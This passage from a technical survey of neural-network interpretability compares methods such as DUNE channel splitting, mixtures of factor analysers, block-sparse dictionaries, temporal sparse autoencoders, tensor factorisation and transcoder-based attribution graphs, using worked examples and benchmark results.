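Three vision-language models also judged pairs of units by their nine strongest images, and DUNE ranked first. DUNE also had the highest similarity score, but the Archetypal SAE had a higher average on SIM@1, with large variation between runs.

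All the methods preserved accuracy on this network. Exact reconstruction mattered more on DINOv2, where the four strongest SAEs reduced accuracy from 84.3% to between 81.3% and 82.9%. PCA is also exact when it keeps every component, but its similarity score on DINOv2 was then 23.4, compared with 36.2 for the original channels.

The similarity score may favour DUNE because the score depends on the layer's own representation. When Bağcı and colleagues used CLIP instead to measure similarity on DINOv2, DUNE's lead over the best SAE was much smaller, at 68.0 to 65.5. Results also varied between networks. On ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, the judges ranked DUNE fourth of six, and its SIM@1 was 18.5, almost the same as the original channels' 18.2.

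The methods also differ in how many factors they use to describe each position. Most of the SAEs had a target of 20 active factors per position, while DUNE has no such limit. Even if each DUNE subunit is easier to interpret, a reader may therefore have many more of them to consider at a given position. Semi-NMF had a different disadvantage, because memory limits restricted its training to only 400,000 tokens.

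DUNE was more reproducible than the SAEs. Across repeated runs on DINOv2, its matched subunits had an average similarity of 92%, compared with 87% for the most stable SAE and 77% for semi-NMF. DUNE has no random starting values, so only rounding in the clustering causes its runs to differ. Splitting a single layer of DINOv2 takes 26 to 30 hours on one GPU, but the divided network takes only about 17% longer to run than the original.

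Bağcı and colleagues compare the properties of PURE and DUNE but do not test the two methods directly against each other. Like DUNE, PURE leaves the network's outputs unchanged and needs no training or labels, but it does not produce units that one can edit. The closest experiment replaces only DUNE's HDBSCAN step with k-means. On DINOv2, this lowered the similarity score from 64.9 to 52.7 but raised SIM@1 slightly, from 34.1 to 35.6.

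### Steering by removing subunits

A more practical test is to remove subunits and see whether one object disappears from a model's description of a picture. Bağcı and colleagues tried this on LLaVA-OneVision, a model that writes captions, using 2,955 pairs of a photograph and an object in it. For each pair, they asked the model a question such as "Is there a dog?" and used activation times gradient to find the units that pushed the answer towards "Yes" over "No". They then changed those units and checked the new caption. They calculated the score by multiplying the share of target objects that disappeared by the share of other objects that remained.

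| Units changed | Target objects removed | Other objects kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original channels | 55.4% | 41.3% | 22.9 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 52.9% | 60.4% | 31.9 |
| DUNE | 69.1% | 56.3% | 38.9 |

The table shows the best result from 45 settings for each method except the SAE, which had four. DUNE worked best with the selected subunits set to zero. Zeroing the equivalent original channels removed only 18.9% of the target objects.

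Part of this difference may come from cancellation. Suppose a channel's value of 1 is the sum of 3 from a dog subunit and −2 from another subunit. Setting the whole channel to zero lowers its value by 1, but setting only the dog subunit to zero lowers the channel's value by 3. The second edit is stronger, whether or not the split has isolated dogs correctly. The original channels and the SAEs also did best when the selected units were pushed below zero. Repeating the test with randomly divided channels would help separate these explanations, but the published comparison lacks this control.

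Even at its best setting, DUNE removed more than 40% of the other objects. Some edits also replaced the target with something similar, changing a train to a tractor in one caption and a pizza to a flatbread in another.

### Language models

DUNE works on language models without changes. Bağcı and colleagues used it to divide the channels in a layer of Gemma 3 270M into an average of about 26 subunits each. One channel that responded to both web code and conversation had subunits for font settings, dates in error logs and discussions of the Middle East.

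The measured improvement was uneven. In one test, a language model described a unit from examples, and the description was used to predict whether the unit would be active on new text. The original channels scored 62.1, DUNE 75.9 and the best SAE 80.7. In a second test, a language model had to find the one passage that did not belong with four others. DUNE scored 20.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, while the best SAE trained by Bağcı and colleagues scored 28.4%. DUNE's score rose to 38.3% when only activations above 75% of a unit's maximum were counted.

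This pattern suggests that the subunits are fairly clear when they respond strongly and mixed when they respond weakly. The weight-splitting rule may be one reason, because any weight that doesn't clearly belong to one subunit goes to all of them, as when the car subunit had an output of 0.2 for a dog. An SAE can discard such remnants as reconstruction error, but DUNE has to keep them in some subunit.

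### Splitting by strength or by explanation

NeuronLens divides a channel by ranges of activation rather than by its inputs, so moderate activations can have one interpretation and high ones another. This could suit a channel such as the one in ResNet-50 that responds strongly to snow and more weakly to dogs. NeuronLens cannot separate the dog and car in the worked example, because both give a value of 6.2. An activation can also be weak because an object is small or partly hidden, which would place one concept in two ranges.

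NeuronScope uses several language-model agents to explain the different behaviours of a polysemantic channel. These explanations can help a reader, but they do not identify which incoming weights produce each behaviour.

### Where the assumption can fail

Any division of a channel's weights adds up to the original channel, so exact reconstruction is not evidence that a split is correct. When Bağcı and colleagues divided the weights at random in DINOv2, the similarity score was 35.7, close to the original channels' 36.2 and far below DUNE's 64.9. The contributions therefore contain information about what a channel is responding to, but this doesn't show that each concept has its own circuit.

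Clustering can fail to separate two concepts that drive a channel through the same units in the layer below. If a single unit there responds to both fur and metal, and it alone drives the channel, the contributions point in the same direction for dogs and cars, so the clustering finds one group. The inputs may differ in earlier layers, but these methods would not detect the difference. Dreyer and colleagues suggest clustering whole circuits as future work.

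The weight-splitting rule can also fail when the clustering succeeds. In the earlier "social security" example, each of the three units responds more strongly to an unrelated phrase of its own. If a channel reads all three with a weight of 1, the contributions are (2, 2, 2) for "social security" and (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4) for the other phrases, so the four clusters are easy to find. But with ρ = 0.5, the rule splits each unit's weight equally between the "social security" subunit and the subunit for that unit's own phrase. The "social security" subunit then outputs 3 for "social security" and 2 for each of the other three phrases. Assigning weights one unit at a time cannot fully separate these concepts because they differ in how they combine the units.

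The opposite problem occurs when different sets of inputs signal the same concept. A network might recognise a dog from the front by its eyes and snout and from the side by its legs and fur, and the clustering would then produce two dog subunits. Foote's two groups for numbers of events could be one concept split in this way, or two separate concepts. DUNE divides each channel independently, so subunits of different channels can also duplicate one another. Bağcı and colleagues suggest removing strongly correlated subunits afterwards.

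Collecting only strong examples leaves out weaker roles. With 100 images per channel, PURE's sample for the ResNet-50 channel that responds to both snow and dogs would probably contain only snow. DUNE's 400,000 examples include much weaker activations, covering roughly the top sixth of the positions it sampled from ImageNet. But a role with fewer than 1,000 examples among them cannot form a cluster at the usual setting. Because the subunits must still add up to the channel, that role's signal goes to whichever subunits contain the relevant weights. In the worked example, an unrelated object that activated both the hair and glint detectors would appear partly as a dog and partly as a car.

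Finally, a split by inputs need not separate a channel's output roles. If z is the sum of two subunits, z₁ + z₂, then raising either by a small amount has the same effect on the output F:

∂F/∂z₁ = ∂F/∂z₂ = ∂F/∂z

Both subunits therefore have the same gradient at any one position. Later layers receive only the sum of the subunits, so they cannot respond differently to the dog and car parts unless other activations distinguish the two.

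A split by inputs can also miss the earlier case in which a channel's role reverses because a later layer compares it with its neighbour. If the same earlier units drive the channel equally at both positions, their contributions are identical and the split assigns both positions to the same subunit. Calculating each subunit's attribution separately at every position can reveal such a reversal. If the dog subunit always supports an output and the car subunit always opposes it, the inputs account for the change of role. If the dog subunit supports the output in some places and opposes it in others, the cause lies in the surrounding context or the later layers.

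## Dictionaries that vary with region, order or position

Most of the factorisations so far use the same list of directions at every position and code each activation vector independently of its neighbours. Several newer methods relax one of these conditions. Some let the available directions depend on where a vector lies in activation space, some compare a token with earlier ones, and some treat image position as a separate axis of the table.

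A method that codes each position using only that position's vector gives identical vectors the same code, however flexible its dictionary is. It does so even when a channel's role differs between the contexts where those vectors occur.

| Method | What it adds | Information used to code a position |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of factor analysers | Separate directions for each region of activation space | That position's vector |
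| Block-sparse dictionary | Groups of directions that switch on together | That position's vector |
| Temporal SAE | Training that favours factors shared by neighbouring tokens | That token's vector |
| Temporal feature analysis | Separate codes for predictable and new content | That token's vector and all earlier ones |
| Tensor factorisation | Separate weights for each place in the image | The activations of the whole image, in their places |

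### Mixtures of factor analysers

A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) treats activation vectors as points that gather in regions, each with its own centre and its own directions of variation. The probability density of a vector x is a weighted sum of Gaussians:

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ), with Cₖ = LₖᵀLₖ + Ψ

Here πₖ is the share of vectors that belong to region k, and μₖ is the region's centre. The rows of Lₖ are its local directions, whose entries are called loadings. Ψ is a diagonal matrix that gives each channel some independent noise. A vector from region k therefore has the form

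x = μₖ + zLₖ + noise

where z gives the distance from the centre along each local direction. Training adjusts the centres, directions, weights and noise to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

To code a new vector, the method calculates the probability that each region produced it. These probabilities, called responsibilities, add up to 1. The method then estimates z within each region and adds up the regions' reconstructions, each multiplied by its responsibility. The result still has the form A ≈ HW. With K regions and R directions in each, W has K(1 + R) rows, but a vector mostly uses the rows of the region it falls in.

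A two-region example shows how one channel can have different loadings in different contexts.

| | Curve | Fur | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of region 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Direction in region 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Centre of region 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Direction in region 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The curve channel has a loading of 1 in region 1, where it rises with fur, and −1 in region 2, where it falls as the wheel channel rises. The curve activation is 5 both at (5, 5, 0), which is one step forwards from the centre of region 1, and at (5, 0, 3), which is one step backwards from the centre of region 2.

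Suppose the regions have equal weights and the noise has a variance of 1 in every channel. The vector (5, 5, 0) is then about 15 million times as probable under region 1 as under region 2, so region 1's responsibility for it is almost exactly 1. The estimate of z is 0.67 instead of 1 because the model attributes part of the deviation to noise.

The method works less well when two patterns occur together. The vector (8, 4, 4) is the sum of the two centres, and NMF could reproduce it by adding a fur factor and a wheel factor. The mixture gives each region a responsibility of 0.5 and reconstructs (5.33, 2.67, 1.33), because it averages regions and cannot add them. A third region could represent fur with wheels, but a layer in which many patterns combine freely would need a very large number of regions.

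The data also determine only the space that the local directions span, not the individual directions, because rotating the rows of Lₖ among themselves leaves LₖᵀLₖ unchanged.

### Regions in language models

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied MFA to the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, they fitted 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, each with ten directions, to 100 million activations, starting from centres found by k-means. The group includes all three researchers who earlier used semi-NMF on MLP activations.

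Some regions were narrow, containing a single token in varying contexts. In a region for the token "National", moving an activation towards the centre promoted words such as "Association" and "Museum". One local direction promoted "Register" and "Historic", another "League" and "Football", and a third "Commission" and "Congress". Other regions were broad, covering a theme such as film genres. In Gemma, adding regions produced more narrow ones, while most of Llama's regions remained broad even when there were 32,000 of them.

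To compare MFA with SAEs, Shafran and colleagues broke 50 activations per method into parts and asked what share of their total length was interpretable. The share was 96% for MFA and 29% for public SAEs, but the two figures come from different tests. For MFA, which divides a vector into a centre and an offset, people judged whether the offset placed the vector among similar examples. For SAEs, which divide a vector into many parts, a language model judged whether each factor's published description fitted the text. A sound SAE factor would fail this test if its description was poor.

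The localisation results are more informative because they come from changing the network's activations. The tests are from the MIB benchmark, which checks whether a method can isolate the part of the activations that carries a given variable, such as the continent a city is in. If it can, replacing that part should change the model's answer accordingly. For MFA and SAEs, the units to replace were learned in a further step. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes DAS, a supervised method that learns suitable directions from labelled examples.

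| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, position of the right answer | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
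| Llama, position of the right answer | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs on all eight tasks, by 3.9 to 15.3 percentage points, though PCA beat MFA on one of them. Part of MFA's advantage may come from the training data, since Shafran and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's own training examples and took the other methods' scores from the benchmark's publication.

The last variable in each group records which option in a multiple-choice question is correct, and it depends entirely on the prompt. In Gemma, accuracy on this variable fell from 80% to 39% when the selection step could use only the centres, while accuracy on the three geographical variables hardly changed. The region alone was therefore enough to capture facts about a place, but capturing information specific to the prompt also required the local directions.

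For steering, Shafran and colleagues moved the last token's activation part of the way towards a region's centre:

x ← (1 − α)x + αμₖ

They tested 250 centres or SAE factors in each setting at 15 strengths, with the same prompt and kind of scoring as in the semi-NMF experiments. In Gemma, MFA's median score was roughly twice that of the SAEs. In Llama, it was about a third higher overall, although layer 8 was an exception. Increasing the number of regions did not consistently improve the scores, and prompting and a supervised steering method both did better than MFA and the SAEs.

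Moving an activation towards a centre also erases part of it. The prompt, "I think that", has little content to lose, so the test doesn't show whether this kind of steering would preserve the content of a longer prompt.

MFA uses only the context contained in the activation vector, so it gives "bat" the same code in "The bat flew away" and "The bat was made of ash". Its loadings describe which channels vary together, not necessarily how later layers use them.

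### Features with more than one dimension

A single SAE direction cannot represent some features, such as the circle of weekdays in GPT-2 or the angle of a curve. A point on a circle needs two coordinates, such as the cosine and sine of the angle.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, instead divide the dictionary into blocks of directions and limit the number of active blocks. Within an active block, every coefficient may vary freely. They assume that an activation is a sum of a few points, each from a different low-dimensional shape:

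x = m₁ + m₂ + …

Unlike MFA, this model adds patterns that occur together. The corresponding objective is

½‖x − zW‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

where z is the list of coefficients. Fel and colleagues derive this objective from a simple probabilistic model in which each block is either off or at a random point inside a ball. The value of λ follows from the model and is higher when the data are noisier or when blocks are active less often.

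Finding the best set of blocks is NP-hard in general, so they propose three approximations:

- The vanilla version calculates the coefficients with a linear encoder and keeps the blocks whose coefficients have the greatest length.
- The Grassmannian version selects blocks in the same way, but makes the directions within a block perpendicular and uses the same weights to encode and decode.
- The group lasso version shrinks every block towards zero and switches off those shorter than a threshold θ.

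Suppose two blocks have the coefficients (3, 4) and (0, 4.5). An SAE that kept only the largest coefficient would select the 4.5 in the second block. The vanilla version would keep both coefficients in the first block, because its length is 5 and the second block's is 4.5. With θ = 1, the group lasso version would multiply the first block by 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, giving (2.4, 3.2).

None of the three versions applies a ReLU to the individual coefficients. A ReLU would change the coordinates of a curve at 135 degrees from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71), which loses the angle. Only a block's length affects whether it is selected, so its axes can rotate without changing the result. The unit to interpret is therefore the whole block, as the local subspace is in MFA.

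In a test on artificial data, Fel and colleagues added together points from known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes, then measured how much of each shape's contribution the best-matching block reproduced. The three versions reproduced between 93% and 97% of the variance, close to the attainable maximum of 99%, while an SAE reproduced about 53%. MFA in its published form also failed to recover the shapes, as expected for sums of patterns. Because the data followed exactly the model that block-sparse dictionaries assume, the test shows that they work when that model is right, but not that real networks follow it.

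### Curves, arches and pretzels

The evidence from real networks comes from vision models. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a summary published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Fel, Kowal and Byun report results for DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. One block responded to arches, and its activation moved smoothly within the block as the image patch moved from the bottom of an arch to the top. Another block followed the parts of a hand from the wrist to the fingertips. The blocks described the activations more compactly than an SAE did, counting the information needed for both the code and the remaining error.

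They also measured each block's stable rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions it uses. By the usual definition, this is the total variance within the block divided by the largest variance along any axis, so variances of 4, 4 and 2 give a stable rank of 2.5. Blocks with 16 directions rarely had a stable rank above 4, and most of the 32,000 blocks used between two and four dimensions. This suggests that many features span more than one direction, although a block could also reach a rank of two by combining two separate features that tend to occur together.

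InceptionV1's curve detectors are a clearer case. Each is tuned to a particular angle, and SAE factors divide the angles similarly. When Fel and colleagues showed the network generated images of curves at different angles, one block's values changed continuously with the angle. Some of the block's components completed one cycle as the curve turned through 360 degrees, and others completed two or more. A component with two cycles has the same value after the curve turns by 180 degrees, which fits an older observation that some curve channels repeat their response every 180 degrees.

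Several curve channels that look like separate detectors may therefore be different readings of one variable. In that case, listing their preferred angles as separate factors splits a continuous variable. But the experiment measured how the block responds to curves, so it does not establish that later layers use the block as a single unit.

Blocks can also be useful for steering. In SDXL, a text-to-image model, Fel and colleagues found a block for pretzels. Moving within it produced pretzels with different twists and knots, whereas an SAE factor can only be made stronger or weaker. Moving within similar blocks changed the brim of a hat or the milk pattern on a cup of coffee.

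Like MFA, these dictionaries receive one vector at a time. They can describe how a channel's activation varies with the angle of a curve, but they cannot distinguish two identical vectors whose neighbours differ.

### Training on neighbouring tokens

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary SAE factors often described superficial patterns, such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence. To make an SAE learn more factors for meaning and context, they used the fact that a topic usually lasts for many tokens, while a part of speech can change with every word.

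A temporal SAE divides its dictionary into high-level factors, which make up 20% of the total, and low-level factors. Its loss for a token with vector x is

‖x − x̂(high)‖² + ‖x − x̂(all)‖² + α × contrastive loss

The first term requires the high-level factors to reconstruct the vector as well as they can alone, so the low-level factors learn to fill in what remains. The contrastive loss compares each token's high-level coefficients, zᵢ, with those of the token before it, zᵢ′, and with those from other texts in the batch:

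−log [exp(s(zᵢ, zᵢ′)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ′))]

where s is cosine similarity. (A matching term starts from the previous token instead.) Suppose the batch contains two texts. If a token's similarity is 0.9 with its own predecessor and 0.1 with the other text's token, the loss is 0.37. If both similarities are 0.9, the loss is 0.69. The SAE therefore cannot reduce this loss by making the same high-level factors active everywhere.

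Bhalla and colleagues tested the factors on Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B with multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects. Temporal SAEs were clearly better than two other kinds of SAE at identifying a question's subject and the question a token came from. All three kinds were about equally good at identifying parts of speech.

The contrast between texts contributed much of this improvement. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced it with a simple penalty on differences between neighbouring tokens, accuracy in Pythia fell by 7 percentage points for subjects and 10 for questions. When they instead compared each token with a randomly chosen earlier one, accuracy rose by 11 points for questions but fell by 10 for parts of speech. The choice of comparison affects which kind of context the factors describe.

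The extra term barely affected reconstruction. In Gemma, temporal SAEs reproduced 75% of the variance, compared with 75% and 76% for the other SAEs, and their factors scored equally well on automated tests of interpretability. Training sorted slow and fast information into separate groups of factors. The high-level factors changed less abruptly between tokens than the baseline's, but the low-level factors changed more abruptly, so the dictionary as a whole was no smoother.

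In steering tests on 30 factors, the high-level factors gave a better balance between expressing the concept and keeping the text coherent. Strong steering with ordinary SAEs often made the model repeat a token. Steering usually adds a factor at every token, which suits factors that normally stay active over a long passage.

A temporal SAE uses the neighbouring token only during training. The trained encoder receives a single vector, so it codes identical vectors identically. The SAE can make context easier to read only where the vector already contains that context. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, some factors stayed active after the subject changed, which suggests that the vectors still carried information from the earlier text.

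### Separating predictable from new content

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) present a method that takes earlier tokens as an input. In the language models they studied, the vectors of up to 500 preceding tokens could account for as much as 80% of the variance in a token's vector. The vectors also occupied more dimensions as the text went on.

An ordinary SAE accounts for neither fact. Its loss sums a separate term for each token, which amounts to assuming that the coefficients at different tokens are independent. It also applies the same limit or penalty on active factors at every position. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the limit on active factors is no greater than the number of dimensions in which the data vary locally, an accurate SAE must sometimes use different sets of factors for neighbouring points. This is one possible cause of feature splitting.

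Their method, temporal feature analysis, reconstructs the vector at token t as

x̂ₜ = (pₜ + nₜ)W

where pₜ is the predictable code and nₜ is the novel code. The calculation has three steps:

1. An encoder converts the vectors of the earlier tokens into codes.
2. An attention layer combines these codes into pₜ, giving more weight to tokens that match the current one.
3. An SAE codes the remainder, xₜ − pₜW, as nₜ.

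The loss is the average of

‖xₜ − (pₜ + nₜ)W‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty on nₜ)

The sparsity limit applies only to the novel code. Context that has built up over a long text does not count towards it, because the predictable code can use any number of factors.

Identical vectors can now have different predictable and novel codes, depending on the earlier tokens. Suppose W contains the factors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the current vector is (3, 2) in two texts. In the first text, every earlier token has the code (3, 0), so the predictable code is (3, 0) and the novel code is (0, 2). In the second, every earlier token has the code (0, 2), so the predictable code is (0, 2) and the novel code is (3, 0). The two codes sum to (3, 2) in both texts.

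The method still cannot separate the two uses of "bat". Both sentences begin with "The bat", so the current vector and all the earlier ones are identical. The difference comes from later words, which the method does not use. It therefore cannot identify a channel's role when that role depends on how the channel is used at later tokens.

Lubana and colleagues trained the method on a billion tokens from Gemma-2-2B. Its reconstruction error was about the same as the best ordinary SAE's, for instance 0.139 against 0.152 on stories and 0.152 against 0.149 on code. The predictable part made up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction by length, but by itself it explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, compared with about 65% for the novel part. A part that hardly changed from token to token would also be long and explain little variance, so the share by length probably overstates how much the method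 learns from context.

In 50 stories with clear boundaries between events, the predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events. The novel codes and ordinary SAE codes mostly grouped tokens by word. In conversations, the predictable codes separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and changed smoothly over time, even though the training data came from a model without conversational training.

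The method also grouped the words of sentences such as "The old man the boat" according to the correct reading, in which "man" is a verb. A further test compared 50 ambiguous sentences with 50 unambiguous versions. The similarity between the subject's code and the verb's code was nearly the same in both sets for the predictable codes, but varied widely for the others. This is weak evidence that the codes represent grammar, because neighbouring tokens share most of their past, and any average over the past would tend to give them similar codes in both kinds of sentence. The same reservation applies to the smooth paths through stories and conversations.

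A test with artificial word maps is harder to explain this way. Lubana and colleagues assigned everyday words such as "apple" and "car" to the points of a small network and gave the model a sequence of 500 words from a random walk through it. The model learned which words were neighbours from the sequence alone. The predictable codes reproduced the layout of the network, while the SAE and novel codes did so only partly. Replacing the last token's predictable code with another word's shifted the model's predictions to that word's neighbours for four of the nine points. Changing the other codes did not have this effect. The success was limited, but it shows that the predictable code can contain relationships that exist only in the context and affect the output.

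Training is less reliable than for an SAE because the two parts are fitted to the same vector, and one can displace the other. In Llama, the novel part often took over and left the predictable part useless, until Lubana and colleagues replaced the limit on active factors per token with a limit for the whole batch. The method worked best around the middle of the network. At a layer about 80% of the way through Llama, the predictable part no longer dominated, perhaps because the model had begun to discard context not needed to predict the next token.

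### Position as a separate axis

Tensor factorisation avoids flattening the activations into a table. It keeps examples, positions and channels as three separate axes and approximates each activation by a sum of products:

T(i, p, c) ≈ Σ_f E(i, f) × P(p, f) × W(f, c)

The activation of channel c at position p in example i is a sum over factors, where each factor contributes the product of a weight for the example, a weight for the position and a weight for the channel. Each factor therefore has one pattern across positions, which the example weight can only make stronger or weaker, whereas NMF on stacked images lets a factor have any pattern of coefficients in each image.

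This restriction can remove the rotation problem even without a sign constraint. Take two images with two factors, two positions and two channels. The tables of the two images are

T₁ = PD₁W and T₂ = PD₂W

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices that contain the strengths of the factors in each image. If all these matrices are invertible, then

T₂T₁⁻¹ = P(D₂D₁⁻¹)P⁻¹

The columns of P are therefore the eigenvectors of a matrix computable from the data. These columns are unique apart from scale and order if the two factors change by different ratios between the images. For example, if fur doubles and wheels stay the same, the ratios are 2 and 1, and the factors are identifiable. If both double, the second table is twice the first and adds no information.

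Kruskal's theorem gives a more general condition, which uses a number r for each of the three sets of weights. This r is the largest number such that any r of the factors have linearly independent weights in that set. An exact factorisation with k factors, where k is at least 2, is unique apart from scale and order if the three values of r add up to at least 2k + 2.

Neuroscientists often observe gain modulation, which Williams and Linderman (2021) describe in *Statistical Neuroscience in the Single Trial Limit*. In gain modulation, the responses of a group of neurons become stronger or weaker together from one trial to the next. In the simplest form, the response on each trial is the average response multiplied by a single number. Several groups whose responses changed in strength independently would provide the differing ratios that the argument above requires.

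A separate position axis can also separate roles that the activation matrix cannot. In the CoinRun game, one factor responded to a white velocity square in the corner and to coins on the right. Suppose a single channel has these two responses, each with an activation of 2:

| Frame | Corner | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

Flattening turns every 2 into an identical row, so one factor reproduces them all. If position has its own axis, the table needs two factors, such as one for the corner and one for the right side.

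However, both factors have the same channel weights. For k = 2, the three values of r are therefore 2, 2 and 1. They add up to 5 instead of the required 6, so the theorem does not apply and the rotation problem returns. Requiring non-negative weights solves it in this example, because one frame contains only the velocity square and another only the coin. The three-way structure therefore helps least when a channel is identical in its two roles.

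The position axis also separates places even when the channel plays the same role in them. If coins appeared on the left in some frames and on the right in others, a single coin detector would need two factors.

### Parts and appearances in image generators

Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2022), in *PandA*, use a more flexible version for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random numbers into realistic images. For image i, they approximate the table of activations as

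Aᵢ ≈ PΛᵢW

Each column of P is a part, such as the eyes, and gives a non-negative weight to every position. Each row of W is an appearance, a pattern of channels that may have negative weights. Λᵢ gives the strength of each appearance in each part of the image. Any appearance can occur in any part, whereas a simple tensor factor ties one part to one appearance.

The method finds P and W by minimising

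Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ − P(PᵀAᵢWᵀ)W‖², with P ≥ 0

The expression in brackets gives Λᵢ directly from the activations. Good reconstruction pushes the parts towards being perpendicular, and perpendicular parts cannot overlap because their weights cannot be negative. The result resembles a set of masks, obtained without drawing them by hand.

The method takes position as an input, so identical vectors in the eyes and the mouth contribute to different coefficients. Each coefficient combines all the positions in a part, so it also includes some of the surroundings. But the method assumes that a part occupies the same place in every image, which is reasonable for portraits with centred faces and much less so for general photographs. For unaligned images, Oldfield and colleagues keep the appearances fixed and adjust the parts separately for each image.

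The factors were tested by editing images, for example by adding an appearance only to the eyes. The score is the change outside the target region divided by the change inside it, so lower is better. The table gives averages for 10,000 generated faces.

| Edit | PandA | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Nose | 1.17 | 1.70 |
| Open mouth | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| Smile | 1.05 | 1.87 |

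PandA's edits were the most local in all four cases, although a score near 1 means the total change outside the region was still about as large as the change inside. Training took less than a minute, compared with about three to six hours for three recent alternatives.

The method found an appearance for "background" in all five generators tested, and this appearance could be used to remove objects from a scene. But removing a tree left its shadow in place, because the edit affects only the chosen positions. These experiments show that the parts and appearances can be used to control an image, but they do not test whether a channel has different roles in different parts.

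### Parameters, regions and labels

Dictionaries with more structure need more parameters and more explanation. An activation vector in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 coordinates, so an SAE with 16,000 factors needs roughly 75 million encoder and decoder weights. An MFA with ten directions per region needs about 25 million parameters for its centres and directions if it has 1,000 regions, 200 million if it has 8,000, and 810 million if it has 32,000.

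The number of labels also grows with the number of regions. Shafran and colleagues label the two ends of each local direction separately because both can be meaningful, so 32,000 regions need labels for 32,000 centres and 640,000 ends. A single vector is easier to describe, since a centre and an offset usually suffice, but the offset has a meaning only within its region. Finding out what a channel does across the whole layer therefore requires comparing its loadings in thousands of regions.

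The number of regions is also a poor measure of the number of concepts. In a sample of 670 regions from the models with 8,000 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. One group of regions, for instance, covered happiness, surprise and other emotions. A channel with different loadings in two of these regions may therefore have one role that varies gradually across the group.

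Blocks are harder to label than single directions because a list of the strongest examples is not enough. If a block represents the angle of a curve, the list would mix all the angles together, so a reader needs a map of what each part of the block represents.

In temporal feature analysis, Lubana and colleagues could label the novel factors with the usual SAE tools, but they studied the predictable codes mainly by comparing whole sets of coefficients. Such comparisons can show that the context has changed without identifying which factors or channels are responsible.

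## Decomposing the computation instead of the activations

Even a good dictionary of activations describes the results of a layer's computation without explaining how one layer's activations produce the next layer's. Several methods instead decompose the computation itself. Some train a simpler layer to imitate the original, and others break up the network's own weights. DUNE also divides weights, but one channel at a time, whereas these methods look for units that many channels share.

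### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but a different target. It receives the input x of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output y, using only a few of its units at each token. These units are usually called features. Leaving out constant terms, a transcoder computes

aₛ = σ(eₛ · x)

ŷ = Σₛ aₛdₛ

where eₛ is the direction that feature s reads, dₛ is the direction it writes, and σ sets weak readings to zero. Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a penalty on the active features.

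This form gives a simple connection between features in different layers. Feature s adds aₛdₛ to the residual stream. A feature t in a later layer reads the stream along eₜ, so the contribution of s to t's reading is

eₜ · (aₛdₛ) = aₛ(dₛ · eₜ)

The product dₛ · eₜ, called a virtual weight, is fixed once training ends. If dₛ is (1, 2) and eₜ is (3, −1), the virtual weight is 3 − 2 = 1, and an activation of 4 contributes 4 × 1 = 4. SAEs fitted before and after an MLP would not give such a weight, because the MLP's nonlinear function lies between them.

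Since aₛ is never negative, s either always supports t along this path or always opposes it. Normalisation, which rescales each token's vector before a layer reads it, can change the strength of the connection but not its sign. Any reversal in the effect of s on t must therefore come from attention or from other features between them.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The virtual weight from feature s to feature t then uses the sum of everything s writes before t reads. Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths a reader has to follow. In one example, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders at each layer.

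Virtual weights are hard to read on their own. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each virtual weight by

(average of aₛaₜ) / (average of aₜ)

A weight of 5 between features that never occur together becomes 0. A weight of 0.5 becomes 2 if s has an activation of 4 whenever t is active. However, a feature that always prevents another from activating also never occurs with it, so the correction reduces some of the strongest negative effects to 0.

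### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how features produced one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues run the model, record its attention patterns and the normalisation factors, and then treat both as constants. They also add an error node at each layer and token, which supplies whatever part of the MLP's output the transcoder missed. With these changes, each feature's reading is exactly the sum of its incoming edges, and the edge from s to t is

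edge = aₛ × w(s, t)

The weight w(s, t) includes every route through the frozen attention heads and, if both features are at the same token, the virtual weight. It can therefore differ between tokens.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 at two tokens, and two attention heads carry information from both to the last token. For each unit of activation, head A's weights raise the score of a particular next word by 1 and head B's weights lower it by 1.

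| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 2 |
| Attention from the last token, head A | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Attention from the last token, head B | 0.1 | 0.7 |
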